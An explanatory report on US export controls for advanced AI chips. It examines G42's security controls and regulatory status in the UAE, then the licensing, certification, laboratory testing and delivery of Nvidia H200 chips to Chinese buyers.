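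Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42. He is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Core42 is G42's cloud computing arm.

### How G42 became an approved recipient

In late 2023, the Biden administration tightened export rules, effectively barring Nvidia's best chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both countries had close technology ties with Chinese companies, as ECFR's *Trump’s AI thaw* recounts, and US officials feared the chips would end up in China. They were particularly worried about G42. According to a Financial Times report that Domino Theory relays, US intelligence officials believed that technology G42 had given to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, later helped extend the range of missiles on Chinese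 military jets. Nobody has published the intelligence behind that belief.

G42 then cut some of its Chinese ties. In 2024 it gave up Huawei equipment and a stake in ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site and a weak source. The sale of a stake is fairly easy to confirm because the buyer also has records, but the removal of equipment is harder because a company can take it out of one building and leave it in another.

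Career staff at the Commerce Department advised against loosening controls on the UAE in 2025, and the administration ignored them, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, which relied on three former officials and two other people. According to Mail.ru's *Politico*, a Russian summary of that story, the risks the staff listed included G42's use of Huawei equipment and services and unsecured systems accessible from outside. The staff may have been describing G42 before its clean-up, or offices that had no American chips. Without the staff's memos or an inspection report, outsiders cannot tell whether G42 finished removing the equipment.

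Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a seat on its board. The investment came with an intergovernmental assurance agreement about how G42 would handle American technology. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, said the UAE signed the agreement and that it led to the design of the RTE, with heavy input from Microsoft and the US government, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). The board seat gives Microsoft some oversight of G42, though board members normally see budgets and strategy rather than server logs. The parties do not appear to have published the agreement, so it is unclear who may inspect G42 under it, what counts as a breach or what the penalty would be.

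During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the US and the UAE agreed on a technology framework that included a 1-gigawatt data center, the start of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). Democrats on the House Oversight Committee later put the deal at 500,000 advanced chips when they asked Commerce's inspector general to investigate it (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). G42 stood to receive far more computing power than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed (Lawfare, *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*). But the framework was not a license, and Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that for a while Commerce did not plan to approve any chips for G42 itself.

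Commerce changed course on November 19, 2025, according to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). The department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent. G42's allowance was 7% of the 500,000 chips in the House Democrats' letter. It was enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). At that ratio, the planned 5-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.75 million chips.

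The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. According to the statement, BIS was discussing the requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance. The UAE's ambassador announced in May 2026 that the first Nvidia chips had arrived, but apparently did not say how many.

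### The Regulated Technology Environment, layer by layer

G42 says it developed the RTE in close coordination with the US and UAE governments and under their guidance. It lists four groups of controls and says they are aligned with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a much looser claim than the Diffusion Rule's security standard would have required. G42 may well do more than it has described, because its license conditions were probably specific. But an outside assessor could not test the RTE against the public description, which does not list individual controls or say how strict they must be.

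**Physical access.** Al Kaissi links the physical part of the RTE to the risk of diversion. An inspector could easily check the hardware at G42's present scale. Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly in racks of 72, so 35,000 chips fill fewer than 500 racks, which two people could walk past in an afternoon. Half a million chips would fill nearly 7,000 racks, and inspectors would have to rely on sampling or software.

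The war with Iran has exposed the danger of military attack, which guards and cages do not address. Strikes hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE in March 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard has also threatened Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI. An attack would destroy some chips and make it harder to account for all of them. BIS would have to accept the operator's count of its losses or send someone to look for serial numbers in the wreckage.

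**Logical access** controls determine who can log in to the systems, as a customer or an administrator, and what they can do there. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the company already had safeguards against diversion and unauthorized remote access, according to Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*. The first batch of chips under the new licenses had not yet shipped, so nobody could have tested the safeguards on those chips in normal use.

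That claim covers only unauthorized access. If G42 sells an account to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, the subsidiary's access is authorized, and G42 does not mention KYC checks among the RTE's four groups of controls. The license conditions may have required such checks.

G42 says it screens staff and follows strict authorization procedures. Screening is likely to be difficult in the UAE, which relies heavily on foreign staff. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workers were educated in the country, while the US figure is nearly 70%, so screeners have to confirm degrees and past jobs in many countries. G42 has not said which employers or connections would disqualify an applicant. Commerce Department staff also reportedly worried about senior managers at G42's Emirati partners who had worked for Chinese technology companies or invested in them. G42's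 staff screening would not cover those managers unless they needed access to the site or its systems.

**Monitoring and logging.** G42 says it monitors and logs activity continuously. Logs are good evidence only if administrators cannot edit them. The usual safeguard is to copy each entry quickly to a system the administrators do not control. G42 has not said where it keeps its logs, how long it keeps them or whether BIS receives copies.

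**Segregation.** G42 says it keeps regulated systems apart from the rest of its business, which would normally involve separate networks, storage and administrator accounts. This is probably the most important layer for a company with G42's history, because it would address much of the Commerce staff's concern. For example, a Huawei switch in a G42 office cannot read data center traffic that never passes through it.

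Segregation often fails at shared services. If one login system serves the ordinary offices and the regulated halls, someone who breaks into it from an office can create an account in the halls. Shared backup systems and administrators create similar risks. An assessor would test for this by trying to reach the regulated network from an ordinary one and comparing the two networks' lists of administrators. G42 has published no results of such tests.

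### The assurance framework announced in February 2026

In late February 2026, G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a further set of controls, which it called an assurance framework. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan at a House hearing. He described it as a voluntary pilot that other large companies might copy (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*).

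The plan centers on a "common operating picture", a military term for a single display that everyone involved can consult. G42 wants it to show continuously where its advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. Helberg told the committee that it could give American policymakers "total transparency". G42 promised only "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean live access to the display in Washington or a meeting every few months.

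It is also unclear how much of this system existed before the announcement. In November 2025, G42 said its chip licenses built on a common operating picture that the two countries had developed together, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, but in February 2026 it said it would establish one. G42 probably meant a shared understanding in November and a technical system in February.

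G42 also plans to verify the location of its chips, but has not said which of several possible methods it will use.

Location checks do not show who is using a chip. For that, G42 plans cryptographic tracking, which it describes as "secure token-level tracking and verification". It does not define "token", a word that can mean either a unit of text in a language model or a digital credential. If G42 means units of text, the system might work as follows:

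1. A server finishes a job and writes a record of the customer, the chips, the time and the number of tokens.
2. It signs the record with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can detect a later change.
3. It adds a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous record. If someone deletes a record, the fingerprints no longer match.
4. It sends the latest fingerprint to officials at regular intervals, so that G42 could not quietly rewrite the whole chain.

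Such a system makes it hard to alter records but does not prove that the server recorded every job. Officials could look for missing jobs by comparing the records with the chips' total activity:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours × share of time busy − recorded chip-hours

For example, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If power readings suggest they were busy 80% of the time, they did about 5.76 million chip-hours of work. If the signed records cover only 5 million, the missing 760,000 equal about 1,060 chips running all month for an unrecorded user.

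Text tokens are a poor measure of AI training, the use that worries US officials most. A chatbot produces tokens for each customer, but a customer that trains a model may rent thousands of chips for weeks and take away only one file of weights. G42 would have to record chip-hours to cover training. The system would also be no more reliable than the KYC check behind each account. US officials would still have to trust G42 if it holds the signing keys and runs the software.

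### What outsiders have confirmed

| Measure | Status by late 2026 | Who vouches for it | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of Huawei equipment and exit from ByteDance | Reported as done in 2024 | Press reports | None published; Commerce staff reportedly still listed Huawei equipment as a risk in 2025 |
| RTE controls | In operation, according to G42 | G42 and, in general terms, US officials | BIS was to monitor compliance under the 2025 approval; no published findings |
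| Delivery of the first chips | Announced in May 2026 | The UAE's ambassador | No public count |
| Location checks and the shared view for officials | Announced in February 2026 | G42; Helberg praised the plan | None known |
| Cryptographic tracking of use | Planned, with no public start date | G42 | None known |

Neither G42 nor the US or UAE government is known to have named an auditor for the RTE. G42's cloud company is listed in a public registry of cloud providers, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for G42 Cloud Technology LLC*. The registry deals with general cloud security, and the entry does not name an auditor or cover export controls.

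Al Kaissi says the State Department called the RTE a "gold standard", but that praise doesn't show that the department tested the RTE's controls. In November 2025, G42 described the RTE as "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines, according to Trade Arabia. That month, Commerce said only that it had approved the exports and that BIS was still discussing the security requirements with G42. BIS may have approved the RTE as part of a license, but neither G42 nor Commerce has published a document that shows it.

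BIS is the outside body best able to check the RTE. It has an export control officer in the UAE, and the November 2025 conditions entitled it to reports. It has not published findings from any inspection.

### The July 2026 rule and Supplement No. 8

BIS changed the UAE's status on July 10, 2026, in a rule published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Until then the UAE had been in Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. BIS moved it to Country Group A:5, alongside close US allies. That move alone would have opened the whole country to chip exports, because BIS was enforcing the general license requirement only for countries in certain D groups. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted recipients on a new list, Supplement No.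 8 to Part 740. (The Supplement No. 8 with the questions for VEU applicants belongs to Part 748.)

| Recipient in the UAE | Controlled chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under License Exception STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |
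| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | Not applicable |
| Any other company | Only if BIS adds it to the list | Only if BIS adds it to the list | Not applicable |

License Exception STA (Strategic Trade Authorization) lets exporters send certain sensitive goods without individual licenses if they meet its conditions. BIS wrote that the American companies could use it to import security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centers. G42 cannot use the exception, as the law firm Steptoe points out, so it can receive the chips more easily than some security cameras.

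A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser and decide within 30 days, and BIS must tell the applicant within five days of the decision. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which sat on the committee for the Data Center VEU program, have no stated role. In its discussion of STA, BIS wrote that it would weigh an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". It gave no separate criteria for companies that want only chips, though it would probably ask them similar questions.

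The rule did not mention the RTE or set any security standard, outside assessment or regular report as a condition of G42's place on the list. BIS estimated that the rule would remove about 50 license applications a year and save exporters 25 hours of work and $950. Each of those applications had also given BIS a chance to ask questions and set conditions.

According to Just Security, the earlier licenses limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centers in the UAE, and those limits ended when the licenses were no longer necessary. The limits may have ended even for chips that G42 already had, because under the EAR, license conditions generally stop applying once the same goods can be sent to the recipient without a license.

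Some duties remained. A chip can go to the UAE without a license only if the recipient and "all end users" are on the list, so G42 could not pass servers to an unlisted Emirati company. This wording probably did not cover a company that rented chips remotely, since BIS had long advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export. The end-use and end-user rules in Part 744 of the EAR still applied, including those on weapons and military intelligence. So did General Prohibition 10, as Morgan Lewis notes. These duties mostly let regulators punish misconduct after someone has discovered it, and they do not require G42 to report who its customers are.

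Al Kaissi said in July 2026 that G42 would keep the RTE as designed and that it made "no sense" to expect otherwise. G42 has good reasons to keep it, above all its need for BIS's approval in April 2027. But after July 10 the public rules did not require the RTE, and it is unknown whether the unpublished 2024 agreement did.

### What "become U.S. companies" might require

In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to reapply for approval if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, but it did not define the phrase. Export control experts said they had never seen such a condition, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

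Several readings are possible, and they would give US officials very different powers. G42 could register a company in Delaware, which costs little and would leave Sheikh Tahnoon in control. It could move its headquarters to the United States, which would put more managers and records within reach of American courts. It could sell a majority of its shares to American investors. The Wall Street Journal reported that Emirati officials had indicated before the rule that this was the plan, and Bloomberg reported exploratory talks in September. G42 could also put its most sensitive operations under US control with a separate board. BIS already looks at a company's headquarters and ultimate parent to decide whether it counts as Chinese. If it applied the same test here, a Delaware registration would not be enough.

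Becoming American might not be enough either. Under the text of the regulation, as distinct from BIS's explanation of it, the approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6 "absent subsequent notice by BIS", with no exception for companies that have become American. G42 could sell a majority stake and still need BIS to publish an extension or move it to the list of US companies.

American control would also weaken G42's "sovereign AI" product, computing that a foreign government can use while keeping legal control of its data. A US company has to comply with American warrants for data it holds abroad, and Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the sales pitch for sovereign AI. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring. In early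 November 2026, G42 said only that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all applicable requirements.

### Does the arrangement bind G42?

Supporters argue that the United States has more influence over G42 as a customer than it would have over a company that bought from China. According to ECFR, Chinese companies offered Gulf states AI platforms with few limits on their use when Washington held back its best chips. G42 now depends on American chips and software and would struggle to replace either. It also risks its chip supply if it misbehaves before the April deadline. Helberg testified that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions with China. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the upgrade by citing the military partnership and the UAE's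 "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse" of American technology. Morgan Lewis expects the security measures that some Emirati companies built for earlier approvals to shape what US officials ask of others in the region.

This argument depends on US officials being able to notice a breach and being willing to act on it. The July rule made breaches harder to notice by ending the license conditions that required G42 to report. Whether officials would act is partly a matter of politics. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and is a large investor in American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to EnterpriseAM, this gives the administration a strong reason to keep allowing the chip exports.

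Critics add that Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, is also a business partner of the president's family. Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump's inauguration in 2025. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Even without that deal, state ownership would complicate enforcement. When BIS suspects a private company of breaking the rules, it can ask the host government for help, but if it suspected G42, it would be asking a government whose national security adviser controls the company.

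Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, raised a wider objection in an August letter to the Secretary of Commerce. She wrote that the UAE was the only country in Group A:5 that belonged to none of the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their controls, and that it had long been a transit point for illegal shipments to China and the Middle East. BIS answers that the UAE has its own system of trade controls and works closely with the American officer stationed there. Both claims can be true, because a country with good laws can still be a smuggling hub if much of the region's trade passes through it. Neither claim is direct evidence about G42's server halls.

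Much of the dispute would be easier to settle if the documents were public. In a letter from Kamlager-Dove's office, members of Congress have asked Commerce for the interagency recommendations and intelligence assessments behind the July decision. The 2024 assurance agreement and the November 2025 license conditions would be at least as useful, since they would show what G42 promised. Companies and governments have legitimate reasons to keep some security details secret, such as guard schedules, but the reasons for withholding an auditor's name, the number of chips or the definition of a US company are less clear.

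BIS restored one of the lost limits in November 2026 through the license requirement in its remote-access rule. The requirement is in Part 744, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains, and being listed in Supplement No. 8 does not exempt anyone from Part 744. G42's suppliers therefore need a license if they know that G42 rents above the rule's threshold to companies from China or other D:5 countries. For a little over four months before the remote-access rule, no published rule had set such a limit for G42.

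## Selling the H200 to China: certificates, laboratory tests and customer screening

BIS put G42 on its approved list in July 2026 without publishing any security standard for the company to meet. By contrast, when it agreed six months earlier to consider sales of older chips to China, it kept the license requirement and made the seller certify a long list of facts about the chips, the buyer and the buyer's customers. BIS can check some of those facts in the United States. The evidence for the rest is in China, where the buyers hold the records and American inspectors need the Chinese government's cooperation.

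President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before then, BIS presumed that it would deny any license to send such chips to China or Macau. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and if the applicant supplies the required certificates. The rule was still in force in early December 2026, and BIS does not appear to have penalized anyone for breaking it.

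### Which chips qualify, and the route they take

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. It often limits how fast a chip can run a large trained model, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token it produces. The H200's bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s, and its TPP of 15,832 is about 25% below the limit. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS gave as an example, is much closer to the TPP limit. AMD advertises about 2,610 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above it. The chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a manufacturer can't qualify by designing a new chip for China that falls just under the limits.

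BIS relaxed its policy only for exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States, pay a 25% tariff and ship them out again, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* explains. The tariff gave the government the 25% share that Trump had wanted. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had warned the company that it could not lawfully just hand over profits, and that the administration then devised the tariff, according to The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. Shipping the chips through the United States also meant that an American laboratory could test them.

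BIS kept its presumption of denial for shipments to China from third countries and for shipments to Chinese companies' data centers outside China. A Beijing company might get a license to install H200s in Beijing, but an application to install them in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial.

### What the applicant certifies

| Subject | What the applicant has to supply | Where most of the evidence is |
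|---|---|---|
| US supply | Data showing that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers | United States and Taiwan |
| Volume | The number of chips shipped to US customers, and evidence that exports to China and Macau stay within 50% of that amount | United States |
| Barred uses and users | Confirmation that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that barred parties will not get remote access | China |
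| KYC | The buyer's description of how it screens its customers | China |
| Remote end users | A list of intended cloud customers from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with parent companies there | China |
| Limits on renting | Verification that a cloud provider will keep barred parties away from the chips and from models trained on them | China |
| Physical security | A description of security at the buyer's site | China |
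| Performance | A laboratory's certificate for each shipment | United States |

An applicant can promise to submit the certificates before export instead of attaching them to the application, so BIS can approve a license before some of the evidence exists. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 17 minutes each, or 28.3 hours in total, which can only cover the time needed to fill in the form.

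The volume cap is the easiest of the commitments to express as a formula:

exports to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × shipments to US customers for use in the United States

BIS measures shipments to China and to US customers in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). Every H200 has the same TPP, so counting chips gives the same answer. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to US customers, it can send up to 500,000 to China. The US count includes all shipments since the chip first went on sale, so the ceiling rises with each US shipment and stops rising when American customers move to newer chips. BIS can compare the figures with sales and customs records, which makes this one of the better certificates. Its weak point is the phrase "for end use in the United States". A cloud company could buy chips in Texas and later move them to a data center abroad, and the seller might still count them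 as US shipments.

The KYC certificate requires much less proof. The applicant gets the buyer's description of its screening procedures and forwards it to BIS, and nobody has to show that the procedures work. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that sellers discuss safeguards with the buyer in advance and ask for periodic certificates afterwards, but the rule does not require this. Data centers in other countries have their own KYC duties, some of which apply only from November 2026.

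The list of remote end users poses a practical difficulty when the buyer is a Chinese cloud company, because a list of its Chinese customers could include nearly everyone who rents from it. The list also covers only the customers intended at the time, and the rule does not mention updating it.

BIS also restricts the transfer of model weights trained on the chips. A buyer that rents out computing power must not transfer these weights to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees. Some Chinese companies, including Alibaba, which also runs a large cloud business, publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. Read literally, the certificate would stop Alibaba from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s. BIS would have trouble enforcing this, because a file of weights does not normally show which chips produced it.

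### Who wrote the license conditions

BIS can attach further conditions to each license, and it has not published the ones for the H200. Around early 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, sent the draft conditions to Teter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter passed them to Chinese buyers (Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu), combined their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented the buyers' position on a call with several US agencies. The committee document is the Republican majority's summary of a closed interview, not a transcript.

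The Commerce Department replied that licensing agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants and that the result "protected national security", according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Consulting a buyer can make sense, since a condition that Chinese law forbids the buyer to meet would be useless. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the edits.

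Nvidia also objected to officials' proposals that sellers identify their cloud customers before sending any chips and vet every buyer ordering more than a few thousand. Teter called the cloud requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Sellers would still have had to vet the largest buyers under the higher threshold, but probably not the carmaker BYD, which BIS approved for 4,000 chips.

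### The laboratory test

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connections to other chips do not exceed what the applicant declared. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and not be controlled by companies from Macau or a D:5 country. It may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the sale except its fee.

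The exporter still chooses the laboratory, which creates the same conflict of interest as in a FedRAMP assessment. BIS tried to offset this by reserving the right to disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that used a disqualified laboratory would lose case-by-case review until they named a replacement, so a careless laboratory would also put its clients at risk. BIS did not require accreditation or prescribe a test method.

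The laboratory does not have to test every chip. It can test a representative sample that it selects itself, which prevents the exporter from handing over a few well-behaved chips. BIS did not set a sample size. For a large batch, the chance that a random sample includes at least one bad chip is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the share of bad chips in the batch and n is the number tested. If 1% are out of specification, each chip drawn has a 99% chance of being fine. The chance that 100 in a row are fine is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the laboratory finds at least one bad chip about 63% of the time.

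| Share of bad chips | 100 tested | 300 tested | 3,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

A laboratory needs to test about 3 ÷ p chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one noncompliant chip, where p is the noncompliant share of the batch. The size of the batch hardly matters unless the laboratory tests a large fraction of it. An assessor looking for ten empty cases among 1,000 servers needed to check slightly fewer than 300 because that was a large fraction of the total.

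Sampling matters less for checking performance than these figures suggest, because all H200s share one design and testing a handful would reveal whether it was too fast. The sample mainly guards against substitution. If someone hid ten chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's next and more powerful generation, among 10,000 H200s, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them only about 26% of the time. But a smuggler would have little reason to send forbidden chips through US customs and a testing laboratory when other routes avoid both.

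An H200 would have to run about a third faster than advertised to reach 21,000 TPP, while an MI325X would have to run only about 0.5% faster. TPP is a theoretical peak that a running program never quite reaches, so the laboratory cannot rely on a speed test alone. It also has to determine how many of the chip's processing units are active and how fast they can run. BIS did not ask the laboratory to check whether the buyer could raise those settings later.

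A passing result is strong evidence that the tested chips perform as declared, but it doesn't show where they will go or who will use them. BIS could have made the test more useful by having the laboratory seal the pallets and record every serial number, so that inspectors could check the list against the chips installed at the destination.

### Checking a buyer inside China

BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certificates, using whatever methods it considered appropriate. It can demand records from companies in the United States to check supply, volume and performance. It has to rely mainly on the buyer's own description and any end-use checks for information about the buyer's guards, customers and KYC checks. Computer logs would provide more information than a visit, but China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign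 law enforcement agencies without official approval.

The seller could check on the government's behalf, since it has engineers, sales staff and a commercial relationship with the buyer. But Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, said he was not aware that the company had verified any of the H200s after shipping them to China, according to Meeks's statement in The New Republic. Nvidia may have made checks he had not heard about, though a general counsel would probably be told.

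Intermediaries weaken the certificates further, because even an excellent account of security at Tencent's data center would give little assurance if the chips first passed through a company with no staff. Chinese buyers asked Nvidia to use two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, as facilitators for H200 sales, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses and ownership ties to companies under US sanctions, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Nvidia named both companies in its license applications, but it is unclear whether BIS approved sales through them.

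When lawmakers asked Teter about reports that the two might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether it mattered if chips were diverted within China. He is partly right, because the United States had already accepted that H200s would be in China. But BIS would have had no reason to ask for the KYC, remote access and military-use certificates if it did not matter whether chips moved from permitted to barred users there.

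According to Khaleej Times, Reuters reported that a Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. The chips may have come from a licensed sale or from the unofficial market, which existed long before the rule.

BIS can still refuse a buyer's next license, which is a real threat to a company that wants more chips. But BIS first has to learn of the breach, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs* reports that members of Congress have been questioning the agency about staff shortages.

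### How many chips BIS approved, and how many arrived

Until November 2026 the public knew little about the licenses. On November 19, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released BIS's licensing tables under the Export Control Reform Act. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and by May 11 BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Under the 50% cap, the two companies could ship that many only if they had sold about 1.76 million of the same models to customers in the United States.

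ByteDance and Tencent, with their subsidiaries, each got approval for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba got approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it had sought, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got approval for the full amounts they requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

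Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies with ties to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew them, and restored them in June. The list is separate from the EAR's lists of military end users, so a company can be on it and still be eligible for a license.

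The tables don't show deliveries, since BIS had marked the approved entries "Approved, not shipped". About ten companies had clearance by May, but none had received a chip, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler told Congress on July 14 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

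By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the government let in the first limited deliveries in August but required buyers to keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. Buyers can meet that condition in Hong Kong, which the EAR treats as part of China.

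Sales then grew. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting import approval from Beijing.

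The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, those chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the quarter's reported sales. The two unnamed people behind the figure may have been wrong, Nvidia may not yet have recorded the sales, or some of the chips may have arrived another way. If the stockpile is anywhere near that size, it is a diversion risk that the certificates barely address, because the applicant describes security at the buyer's site and these chips are in warehouses. CNA also reports that an eight-chip H200 server was on offer in mainland China for more than $900,000 by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

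On November 17, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The licenses and the rule remained in place.

### The dispute over the policy

Kessler argued in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei gets a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Supporters can add that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chip.

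Beijing's conduct partly undercuts Huang's argument. China restricted H200 imports even after Washington allowed them, so Huawei got much of its protection from its own government. But Chinese companies kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips at very high prices, which suggests they would buy far more if Beijing let them. Under looser American rules, Beijing at least bears the consequences of refusing the chips.

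Opponents see the same Chinese demand as a reason to block sales. Chinese companies want the H200 because Chinese chips do not yet match it, particularly for training models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China any powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and Nvidia profits from selling to them, so neither Amodei nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is neutral.

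The quantities approved for sale strengthen the opponents' case. The approved chips have an aggregate TPP of at least 13.9 billion. That is more than 1,100 times the threshold at which BIS began, in November 2026, to require a license for renting computing power to Chinese groups. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended both policies that month, saying the proper chip restrictions were in place. The strongest defense of allowing the sales while restricting rentals is that BIS could examine each H200 sale before approving it.

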